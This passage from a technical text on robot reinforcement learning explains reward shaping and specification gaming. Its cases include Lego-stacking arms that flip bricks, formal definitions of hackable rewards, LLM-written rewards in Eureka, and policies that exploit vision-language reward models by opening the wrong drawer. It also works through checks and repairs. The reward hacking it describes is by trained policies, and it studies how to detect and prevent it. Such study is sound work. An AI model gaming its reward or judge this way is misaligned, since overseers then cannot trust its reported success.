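The most detailed manipulation case comes from the Lego-stacking project by Popov and colleagues, whose experiments with start states appeared earlier. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. They built their shaped rewards from five components:

| Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| The point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
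| The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| The bricks are stacked | 1 |
| The fingers approach the first brick (smooth) | 0 to 0.125 |
| The held brick approaches the stacking site (smooth) | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The ranges suggest that the reward for a later stage replaces the reward for an earlier one. The researchers compared four combinations, training ten agents with each. They then repeated the comparison, starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper.

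| Reward | Starting with both bricks on the table | With some starts in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stack only | Did not learn the task | Still did not learn it |
| Grasp and stack | Learned to grasp, very slowly | Some agents learned the full task |
| Reach, grasp and stack | Learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further | Improved |
| All five components | Learned the full task | Learned it faster and more reliably |

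With all five components of the shaped reward, agents learned to stack within 10 million transitions, which is less than ten hours of practice on 16 simulated robots. Agents could not learn to stack from the same starting positions with the sparse reward.

Popov and colleagues took an average return above 100 as a sign that a policy could stack robustly. An arm that only held the brick in the air could not reach 100, because holding it for all 150 steps would earn at most 37.5 from the fixed grasping reward, or 75 with the smooth term.

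The researchers also reported three unexpected failures from when they were designing the reward components. Some arms grasped the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking, some held the brick but did not stack it, and others flipped it over to collect the grasping reward.

### Why an arm would refuse to stack

Popov and colleagues say the arm does not go on from grasping to stacking because it stops receiving the grasping reward before it starts receiving the stacking reward. Whether trying to stack is worthwhile despite that gap depends on the arm's skill.

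An arm holding the brick with 100 steps left would earn 100 × 0.25 = 25 if it kept holding. If it tries to stack the brick instead, it earns nothing for ten steps. A successful attempt then earns 1 for each of the remaining 90 steps, while a failed one drops the brick out of reach and earns nothing more. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected return is 90p, ignoring discounting. This is more than the return from holding only if p is above 25/90, or about 28%.

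An arm that has just learned to grasp is unlikely to stack well. Trying to stack usually lowers its return, so training makes further attempts less likely and the arm gets less of the practice it needs.

The smooth term for approaching the stacking site seems to make this worse. An arm hovering near the site can earn about 0.5 per step, or 50 over the remaining 100 steps, so the required success rate rises to 50/90, or about 56%. Yet only the version with the smooth terms learned the full task from the ordinary starting positions.

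The probable explanation is that the smooth term also changes the chance of success. Without it, the arm earns the same reward for holding the brick anywhere above the 3 cm line, including far from the second brick. With it, the arm learns to hold the brick just above the stacking site, where a small random movement can complete the stack. A failed attempt from there is also less likely to lose the brick, which makes trying much cheaper:

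| Reward for holding | Success rate needed if failure loses the brick | Success rate needed if the arm keeps the brick and resumes holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 per step | 28% | 4% |
| 0.5 per step | 56% | 11% |

If the smooth term also continues to give reward during the attempt, the arm no longer goes ten steps without reward. An arm that never loses the brick then gives up no reward by trying. Popov and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

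One fix is to increase the reward for stacking. In the original example, raising it from 1 point per step to 10 lowers the success rate needed for a stacking attempt to beat holding from 28% to about 3%. Another fix is to reward the grasp with a potential-based bonus, so that any attempt with a chance of success beats holding, as in the earlier plug-and-socket example.

*Specification Gaming Examples* describes a related fault in a wheeled line-following robot from 2004. The robot was rewarded for staying on its track, and it learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns instead of following the track round a bend. It stayed on the track the whole time, but the reward did not depend on moving forward along it.

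### A grasp that is no use later

The grasping reward depended on the brick's height, not on how the fingers held it. A grip that covered the brick's underside therefore earned as much as one that left the underside free to fit onto another brick.

Suppose an episode lasts 150 steps and the arm earns 0.25 for each step after it grips the brick. If the awkward grip takes 20 steps and the useful one takes 30, the awkward grip earns 130 × 0.25 = 32.5 and the useful one earns 120 × 0.25 = 30. Until the arm has stacked a brick, its training data contain no evidence that the slower grip is better. It may practise the awkward grip for thousands of episodes before it stacks a brick by accident.

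Unlike the progress bonus for the bicycle, this reward ranks the best behaviour highest. An arm that takes 30 steps to get a useful grip and stacks the brick by step 60 can earn about 90 points afterwards. But training may never find that behaviour. A condition on the grip, such as requiring the fingers to hold the sides of the brick, would help, but the engineer has to know which grips work. Starting some episodes with the brick already held properly avoids the need to write that condition, and it improved the results of every shaped reward that Popov and colleagues tried.

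### Measuring the wrong thing

The paper's reward table describes a brick 3 cm above the tabletop as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". This assumption failed for a flipped brick because the program measured its height from the wrong point.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward differently in DeepMind's 2020 post, where the agent was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face and met the task's stated objective by flipping the brick. According to the paper, which is the better source for what happened, the flip earned only an intermediate reward for grasping, and a separate reward for stacking was still available. By that account, the fault was in a shaping term rather than in the success test.

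The two accounts also call for different repairs. To reward the final outcome, Krakovna and colleagues propose requiring the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. A reward for grasping can't use the second condition, because the brick is not yet in place. It could instead depend on the height of the brick's centre and on whether the fingers are touching the brick on both sides.

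Two other entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* have a similar cause:

- A hobbyist trained a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with a reward for speed and a penalty for triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.
- A simulated pancake robot learned to throw the pancake as high as possible, which maximised its time away from the ground.

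In each case, the designer measured a side effect of good behaviour. A careful driver rarely triggers a bumper and a good cook keeps the pancake off the floor, but a robot can achieve both results without driving carefully or cooking well. The designer can fix this by measuring the intended condition more directly, such as whether the pancake is in the pan.

### A formal definition of a hackable reward

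Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a *true reward*, which captures what the designer wants, with a *proxy*, the reward used in training. Writing J for a policy's expected return, the pair is *hackable* if there are two policies A and B such that

J_true(A) < J_true(B) and J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B).

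Switching from B to A raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The definition always refers to a particular environment and set of policies.

In the stacking example, the true reward could be 1 for each step with the bricks stacked and 0 otherwise. The proxy adds 0.25 for each step of holding. With 100 steps left, the returns are:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Keep holding | 0 | 25 |
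| Try to stack, 20% success | 18 | 18 |
| Try to stack, 95% success | 85.5 | 85.5 |

The first two rows are enough to make the pair of rewards hackable, because trying earns more true reward than holding but less proxy reward. The rewards' agreement about the skilled arm in the last row doesn't change this.

#### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues considered the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities in each state. They proved that a proxy reward is unhackable over this set only if either it or the true reward is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or the two rewards are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order.

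The proof treats a policy's return as a sum over state-action pairs, where each pair's reward is multiplied by how often the policy uses it, with later uses discounted. If two rewards weight these frequencies in genuinely different ways, some small change to a randomised policy will raise one sum and lower the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not prevent this, because small changes are still possible within that group.

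Potential-based shaping passes this strict test because it leaves the order of policies unchanged, but the reward for holding a brick and a bonus for touching a ball both fail it.

#### What the theorem means for sparse rewards

The theorem also applies to sparse rewards. A success test is a proxy if it leaves out anything the designer cares about, and the arm that moved the table exploited such a test. A sparse reward is safe from gaming only if its test ranks policies exactly as the designer would.

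One of the paper's examples resembles a success test. The true reward is a smooth hump that peaks in the centre, and the proxy is a step that gives the same reward everywhere within a certain range. This pair is hackable, even though the step looks like a harmless simplification.

The sparse reward in FetchPush, which counts any block within 5 cm of the target as a success, can give a higher score to an arm that the designer would value less. A designer might value a block exactly on target at 1, a block 4.9 cm away at 0.62 and a block 5.1 cm away at 0.59. An arm that always leaves the block 4.9 cm away passes every time, with an average value of 0.62. An arm that puts the block exactly on target half the time and 5.1 cm away the other half passes only half the time, but its average value is about 0.80.

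A sparse reward that no policy in a given set ever earns is trivial on that set and therefore unhackable, but it is also useless for training those policies.

#### How strict the definition is

A reward is hackable if it puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never produce either of them, so a robot may never exploit a hackable reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest that later versions could ignore small differences or account for how likely training is to find each policy. Their proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, which a robot arm doesn't have.

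The result is less severe for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies in such a set don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. Rewarding the robot for only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice that earns more reward is worse for the owner. Rewarding it for only the attic is not safe, because it then earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning both of the other rooms, which would be worth more to the owner.

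*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 one and uses it to prove a guarantee for its own method of correcting rewards.

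Under the newer definition, the bicycle's progress bonus is hackable, because a rider that wobbles towards the goal and sometimes arrives does better on the true task than one that circles forever. The payment for holding a brick would probably not count as hackable, because the best policy for the proxy is to stack reliably, provided the arm can learn to do so. Popov and colleagues' trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. Training could still produce an arm that holds the brick without trying to stack it, because the definition concerns the best policy, which training may not reach.

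### Whether better learners exploit rewards more

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's capability affects gaming. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated problems: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents of different capability on the faulty rewards and scored the agents on the true rewards.

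The faults came in three types, which also occur in robotics. *Misweighting* includes the right terms but gives them the wrong importance, as with the large reward for holding a brick. An *ontological* error uses the wrong quantity to represent an idea, such as height for a grasp. A *scope* error measures the right quantity in too few places, as with a Roomba that has bumpers only on the front.

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward dropped with five of the nine faulty proxies, and in four of those five cases it fell suddenly at a certain network size as the agent switched to a different strategy.

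In one traffic problem, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car permanently on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway moved faster, so the average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because the stopped car never finished its journey.

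Agents learned to exploit the proxy reward even when it was highly correlated with the true reward. In most of the cases checked, the two rewards were positively correlated even in the behaviour of agents that had learned to exploit the proxy. An engineer therefore can't rule out gaming by showing that episodes with high proxy reward usually look good.

The evidence is a limited guide to robot arms. None of the problems involved manipulation, and four of the nine faulty rewards caused no drop in true reward. When Pan and colleagues gave agents finer control or better information, the true reward fell, but the proxy reward stayed about the same or showed no clear trend, so those tests don't show agents gaining from an exploit.

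The brick and bicycle examples suggest that greater skill helps when the best policy for the proxy reward is the intended one, and makes the problem worse when it is not. An arm that stacks successfully 20% of the time earns more reward by holding the brick, while one that succeeds 90% of the time earns more by stacking it, so greater skill removes the failure. A more skilled cyclist, however, can circle for longer without falling.

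Later work has considered limiting how strongly training optimises the reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting optimisation, restricting the available policies, or avoiding reward optimisation altogether. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for limiting optimisation power. Such limits can also keep a robot arm from learning a difficult task.

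### Rewards written by language models

Engineers have usually found reward formulas by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported working this way, and 89% said that the rewards they designed were less than optimal. Eureka hands the job to a language model, originally GPT-4:

1. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
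2. The system trains a policy with each one that runs.
3. It scores each policy with the task's own success measure and keeps the best reward.
4. The model receives a summary of how each term in that reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, for a total of 400 candidate rewards. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. They matched or beat the human ones on 15 of 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands.

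#### What selection catches

Choosing rewards by the task's success measure protects against many of the failures described above. If a candidate reward trains the arm to hold a brick forever, the policy stacks nothing and scores zero, so almost any other candidate would be chosen over it. But selection also optimises the success measure itself. If 1% of candidates produced a policy that exploits a flaw in that measure, the chance of at least one appearing among 400 would be 98%, and its high score would make it more likely to be selected.

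Selection can also leave mistakes in place if they don't lower the score. Ma and colleagues illustrate how the system improves its own code with a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. An early version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. A revision corrected this.

The improved code also adds a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5, but the penalty, exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), shrinks as the speed rises. Before weighting, it is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and only 0.007 at 1.5, so the hand can avoid most of the penalty by spinning the object faster.

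#### Later systems

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reimplements 14 methods for designing rewards, most of which use language models. Many of them, like Eureka, select candidates by a benchmark score. Others use different evidence:

- REvolve (2025) was designed to use people's preferences between videos of the trained policies.
- A 2025 system for the racing game Gran Turismo has one model describe pairs of clips and another choose the better driver, then collects human feedback on the winner.
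- RDA (2026) has a vision-language model score images of each attempt. Its designers had observed that feedback based only on success rates produced policies that reached the goal while ignoring the instruction.

CARD (2025) can reject a reward before training a policy with it. It keeps episodes from earlier rounds and checks whether the new reward scores the successful ones higher than the failed ones. This is similar to searching for the misordered pairs in Skalse and colleagues' definition, but CARD compares single episodes instead of average returns, so it would probably miss the case where the policy avoids stacking.

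For example, an arm that lifts the brick at step 20 and holds it until step 150 scores 32.5. An arm that holds it for 116 steps, spends ten steps stacking it without reward, and leaves it stacked for the last four scores 33. The successful episode scores higher, so the reward passes the check. The arm still avoids stacking because it might drop the brick, and a comparison that starts from successful attempts leaves out that risk.

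Repeated revision did not generally bring the machine-written rewards closer to the benchmarks' own. The researchers tracked four methods over five rounds, using a distance measure that ignores potential-based shaping. Among 40 combinations of method and manipulation task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. A reward's distance from the benchmark's own was also almost unrelated to how well the trained policy scored. A reward can therefore differ from the intended one, and be hackable in the strict sense, while still training a useful policy.

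#### Gaming in the 2026 tests

Two of the paper's authors also watched recordings of trained policies and rated whether each policy completed its task and whether it did so as they expected. In tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. The raters judged the movement in all nine unnatural, and in some the humanoid flailed frantically.

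An odd gait is not necessarily gaming, so the researchers also wrote two simple policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards, the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's reward, which a better search for training rewards would not correct.

The most serious example involved a simulated robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the task but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300 kg mass. It scored poorly on the benchmark's separate measure of human preferences. Selecting rewards by the main score alone would have kept this policy.

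The human ratings matched the benchmark scores fairly well on ordinary manipulation tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but only weakly on the tasks with patients (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both of them authors. The simulator measured the excessive force, so that result doesn't depend on the raters' judgement. An engineer could use the measurement to reject any policy that exceeds a safe force limit, however well it scores on the task.

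## Using a learned model to judge success

In a simulator, a program can read a brick's height or the force on a patient's arm and calculate a reward from it. A real robot has cameras and joint sensors, but none of them directly measures whether a cup is on a plate, so a person or a trained model has to judge each attempt. A policy can learn to exploit such a model's mistakes, and a 2026 experiment shows that this can happen while the policy's success rate is rising.

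### Where a real robot's reward comes from

Rewards on physical robots usually come from people who label episodes by hand or from hand-written formulas that take a lot of trial and error to tune (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026, *RoboReward*). The formulas often depend on fragile cues, such as tracking coloured pixels in part of the camera image to check that an object is in place (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026, *From Demonstrations to Rewards*). A shadow or a coloured sleeve could make this check give the wrong result.

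A *success classifier* replaces the formula with a network that learns to tell images of success from images of failure. HIL-SERL's classifier, described earlier, learned from examples that an engineer had collected. VICE uses images of the finished task as positives and, instead of collected failures, the states that the policy visits as negatives. It keeps updating the classifier as the policy changes. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) takes its positives from the last few frames of each demonstration. If the classifier separates the two groups too well, nearly every state scores zero and the reward is sparse again. To prevent this, *Self-Improving Robots* regularizes the classifier and trains it on randomly cropped and shifted images.

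A model can also learn a reward from comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, fitted a reward network to people's choices between pairs of short clips. As *B-Pref* (2021) explains, the network adds up its predicted rewards over each clip, and the probability that a person prefers clip A is

exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)],

where R_A and R_B are the two totals. If the totals are 3 and 2, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices that people made.

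All of these models need new data for each new task. A vision-language reward model instead takes a video and a written instruction, so an engineer can try it on a task it has never seen. RoboReward grades a finished episode from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates progress and the probability of success at every frame, and can also predict which of two videos shows the task done better. Robo-Dopamine's progress score, discussed earlier, is another reward of this type.

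Training such models requires examples of failure, but most robot recordings show successes. Lee and colleagues created failures from successful recordings by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction "clean the pot on the stove" and counted it as a failure. They call this the inverse of hindsight experience replay (HER), which turns failures into successes. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

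Liang and colleagues also played parts of successful videos backwards to show progress being undone. Their comparisons let them use real failures that nobody had graded, because the model only has to learn that a success is better than a failure at the same task.

### Two early exploits

Both kinds of learned reward had problems early on. In the 2017 work on human preferences, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the object to the people comparing the clips. The network had learned their preferences correctly, but those preferences were based on a misleading view.

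*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) addresses a robot that had found an arm pose which a goal-image classifier wrongly labeled a success. The paper calls this the classifier exploitation problem and gives two remedies. In one, a person labels a few dozen of the states the robot reaches, only about 0.1% of the data. The other, VICE, requests no labels and uses all the states the robot reaches as negative examples for the classifier. If the policy keeps returning to a wrongly labeled pose, that pose is therefore repeatedly added to the negatives.

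The large vision-language models usually stay fixed while the policy trains, so they don't correct themselves in this way.

### The wrong drawer

Liang and colleagues noticed that RoboReward often gave its highest score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. This scoring error ended the episode early and reinforced the behaviour. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the HIL-SERL team) found the same weakness in Robometer and measured its effect on a policy.

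The instruction in their main task is to open the middle drawer of a chest in a simulated room. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. The researchers judged outcomes from the simulator's state, which the reward models never received.

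Each training run started with the same policy, which had learned from demonstrations, and fine-tuned it with PPO for 5,040 episodes. In some runs, the reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the episode. In others, it was RoboReward-8B's grade. Control runs used the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

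| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The success rate and the rate of opening the wrong drawer both rose in all five Robometer runs. The control runs started from the same policy and used the same algorithm and number of episodes, so the difference comes from the reward. An engineer tracking only the success rate would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% and might have been satisfied, although the robot now opened the wrong drawer in a quarter of its attempts.

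Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials for the starting policy, 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure and 24.2% after training on Robometer. The last two rates clearly differ, but the size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 percentage points. Success rose from 10.8% to 20.0% with the simulator's measure and to 17.5% with Robometer, but the difference between these two results is too small to show which measure led to more successes.

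### Why the usual checks pass

Besides watching the success rate, an engineer would normally check that the reward model can tell successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks good, but it was only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

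The overall figure is a weighted average. The starting policy failed 424 times in 512 attempts, and only 72 of those failures involved the wrong drawer. In most of the other 352 the robot made little progress, and Robometer told these from successes with an AUROC of .914. The overall result is therefore

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850.

A model can get a high score on this check by recognising robots that achieve nothing.

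To find out what Robometer was responding to, the researchers kept the videos and changed the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged .75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged .60. Robometer could detect that a robot was opening a drawer, but it didn't reliably use the word specifying which one.

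Its training may explain this. Liang and colleagues paired videos with the wrong instructions, but they took those instructions from other tasks in a very large collection, so a model can reject most of these pairs by noticing that the action or scene doesn't match. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

### Which outcomes training makes more common

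A wrong-object failure doesn't have to score higher than a success for training to encourage it. Luo and colleagues explain why with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. Write π₀(τ) for the probability that the starting policy produces episode τ, π(τ) for the new policy's probability, and r(τ) for the episode's score. Training maximises

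Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The constant β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a small β means strong optimisation.

At the best π, shifting a little probability from one episode to another can't increase the total. This requires r(τ) − β log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] to be the same for every episode, and rearranging gives

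π(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each episode's probability grows or shrinks according to its score.

Now group the episodes by outcome. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the new probability of an outcome is approximately

old probability × [1 + (its average score − the average score of all episodes)/β].

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the overall average, which is low when the policy mostly fails. On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 for all attempts. Both outcomes scored far above the overall average, so both became more common, replacing attempts in which the robot had achieved little.

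#### An example with invented scores

Suppose a policy succeeds in 20% of its attempts, handles the wrong object in 15% and achieves nothing in 65%. The reward model gives successes 0.8 and attempts that achieve nothing 0.1. The table applies the exact formula with three possible scores for wrong-object failures. Each cell gives the new rates of success and wrong-object failure, in that order.

| Score for wrong-object failures | Weak optimisation (β = 1) | Moderate (β = 0.25) | Strong (β = 0.05) |
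|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30%, 21% | 59%, 30% | 91%, 9% |
| 0.9 | 29%, 24% | 43%, 48% | 15%, 85% |
| 0.1 | 33%, 12% | 80%, 4% | 100%, 0% |

When wrong-object attempts score 0.7, the reward model ranks the outcomes correctly, yet wrong-object failures double before they decline. The decline starts only once the idle attempts have nearly gone and the average score has risen above 0.7, and real training may stop long before then. When wrong-object attempts score 0.9, success more than doubles at first and then collapses, so an early rise in the success rate does not rule out later failure.

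Luo and colleagues saw such a collapse in separate experiments, where training changed only which of 24 fixed noise patterns was fed into the policy. In one run with GRPO and Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

The formula is only approximate for the main experiments, because fine-tuning the whole policy can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Its estimates, based on the starting policy's attempts and the overall gain in reward, were still fairly close. It gives a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, compared with measured rises of 10.0 and 10.2.

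### A prediction made before training

A stronger test is to predict a result before running the experiment. Luo and colleagues gave a robot the task of putting a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by position, regardless of colour. If the policy shifted towards one position, it would stack whichever cube was there more often and the other less often.

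Decoy stacks should then be compared with target stacks, not with the average over all attempts, because a stacked decoy mainly takes the place of a stacked target. Decoys should become more common only if they score higher than targets. Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks when the decoy was in the second position and was nearly the same red as the target.

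| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red and blue decoys in training | No increase | 18% → 0% |

In the last arrangement, the policy had to choose one position for both decoys. The blue decoy scored so low that the first position was better on average. Success reached 88% and 84% in the two arrangements where the researchers predicted no increase. Training on the simulator's true signal removed wrong-object stacks, even in the arrangement where training with Robometer had more than tripled them.

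The result also shows that the rule depends heavily on choosing the right comparison. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks averaged .52, compared with .34 for all attempts. Anyone applying the drawer version of the rule would have wrongly predicted an increase. The researchers avoided this mistake because they had studied how the starting policy chose its cube.

### Checking the reward and repairing it

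The rule leads to a check that an engineer can make before training:

1. Run the starting policy and label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
2. Score the same attempts with the reward model.
3. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace.
4. If the wrong-object failures score higher, expect training to make them more common.

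The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in these experiments, about a tenth or less of one training run. On a real robot, a person can label the videos. On the Franka arm's videos, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of .59, compared with .10 for all its attempts, so the check would have caught the problem there too. The check's predictions were correct in all nine main studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. However, the nine studies cover only two tasks, and the engineer has to know which failures to look for. The check also can't be used if the starting policy never handles the wrong object, because there are no such failures to score.

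Three obvious repairs don't work. Gentler optimisation only slows the increase. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the correct instruction makes the problem worse, because Robometer gives successes a higher score under the wrong instruction. The third repair cancels the reward whenever the robot moves an object that the instruction didn't name. But in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre, and training with this rule cut the number of successes to 25.

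In their successful repair, a program uses the simulator after each attempt to put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, then renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. A robot that wrongly opened only the upper drawer now appears to have opened nothing. On the drawer task, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, below the overall average of .27.

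Training on the edited images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, similar to the results of training on the simulator's true measure. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and the policies no longer stacked the wrong object. On the physical arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

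The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and redraw a scene. It also assumes that the task never requires moving an object the instruction doesn't name. If the instruction were to put an egg in a lidded pan, the program would put the lid back on and could hide a success. With labelled attempts, an engineer can train a success classifier instead. Luo and colleagues trained a small one on 384 labelled episodes from the simulator and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. From a different starting policy, this raised success by 15.5 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged.

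### How often the judges are wrong

Other work from 2026 has found several kinds of mistake besides the one in the drawer experiments. Gumbsch and colleagues used a general vision-language model to decide whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. The model often reported success when the robot had only picked up the nut. In five training runs, the reward rose steadily but the robot never completed the task.

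They improved the instruction instead of the model. A second model rewrites the instruction up to 100 times, testing each version on a few demonstrations that a program has cut off at every possible point. The score for an instruction is

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

The weight is small because false positives do much more harm in training than false negatives, but this also favors instructions that lead the model to reject everything. Such an instruction scores 1.00, while one that leads the model to accept every success and 2% of the unfinished clips scores only 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues noticed that the search could get stuck on an instruction that rejects everything, so they repeat it from different starting points and keep the best result. The rewritten instructions improved learning on a range of simulated tasks, and a real Franka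 arm trained with them learned to put a lid on a pot. But the unfinished clips all come from people or programs doing the right task, so the search includes no examples of the wrong object for the model to reject.

#### Wording

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, kept the video of each attempt fixed and reworded the instruction. One model gave the same attempt a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Their benchmark has 2,390 attempts and 21,673 rewordings, and three language models screened out any rewording that changed the meaning.

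The researchers counted how often a model scored the same attempt as a failure (1 or 2) under at least one wording and a success (4 or 5) under another. When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the desired result, this happened for 61% of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9% with the smaller RoboReward model. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. RoboReward's lower rate may be partly due to familiarity, since the attempts come from the test set that Lee and colleagues built alongside its training data, although the two sets contain different tasks.

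Using one wording throughout a training run avoids contradictory rewards, but the run may still receive the same wrong reward every time. An engineer can check for this error with little effort by scoring a few recorded attempts under several wordings.

#### Recognising failure

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests 13 models on whether they can tell if a robot succeeded in each of 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. On assembly tasks, where the outcome can depend on whether a part is fully seated, no model scored above 0.60.

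RoboReward-8B scored 0.62 on FailBench, which is surprising because it had the lowest error of 22 models on Lee and colleagues' own benchmark. The tests do differ, since FailBench requires a yes or no rather than a grade. But even on the attempts that FailBench took from RoboReward's data, RoboReward-8B scored 0.71, compared with 0.86 for Gemini 3 Flash. All five models that specialised in detecting robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from, which suggests that they had learned patterns specific to particular datasets.

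When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to predict success, and longer reasoning did not fix this. Cropping the video to the relevant part of the scene helped a little, raising Gemini 3 Flash's average from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong.

When a robot rarely succeeds, a judge with 77% accuracy can give most of its rewards to failures. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts and the judge correctly classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures. It will reward about 39 successes and 219 failures, so 85% of rewards will go to failures. If the mistakes were random, learning could still work, because a success would be more than three times as likely to earn a reward as a failure. Mistakes tied to a particular behaviour, such as opening the wrong drawer, are more dangerous because the policy can produce more of that behaviour.

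### What learned rewards have achieved

Despite these faults, policies trained on learned rewards often improve a great deal. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward on a real WidowX arm for two tasks that the reward model had not seen, and tested each policy 20 times.

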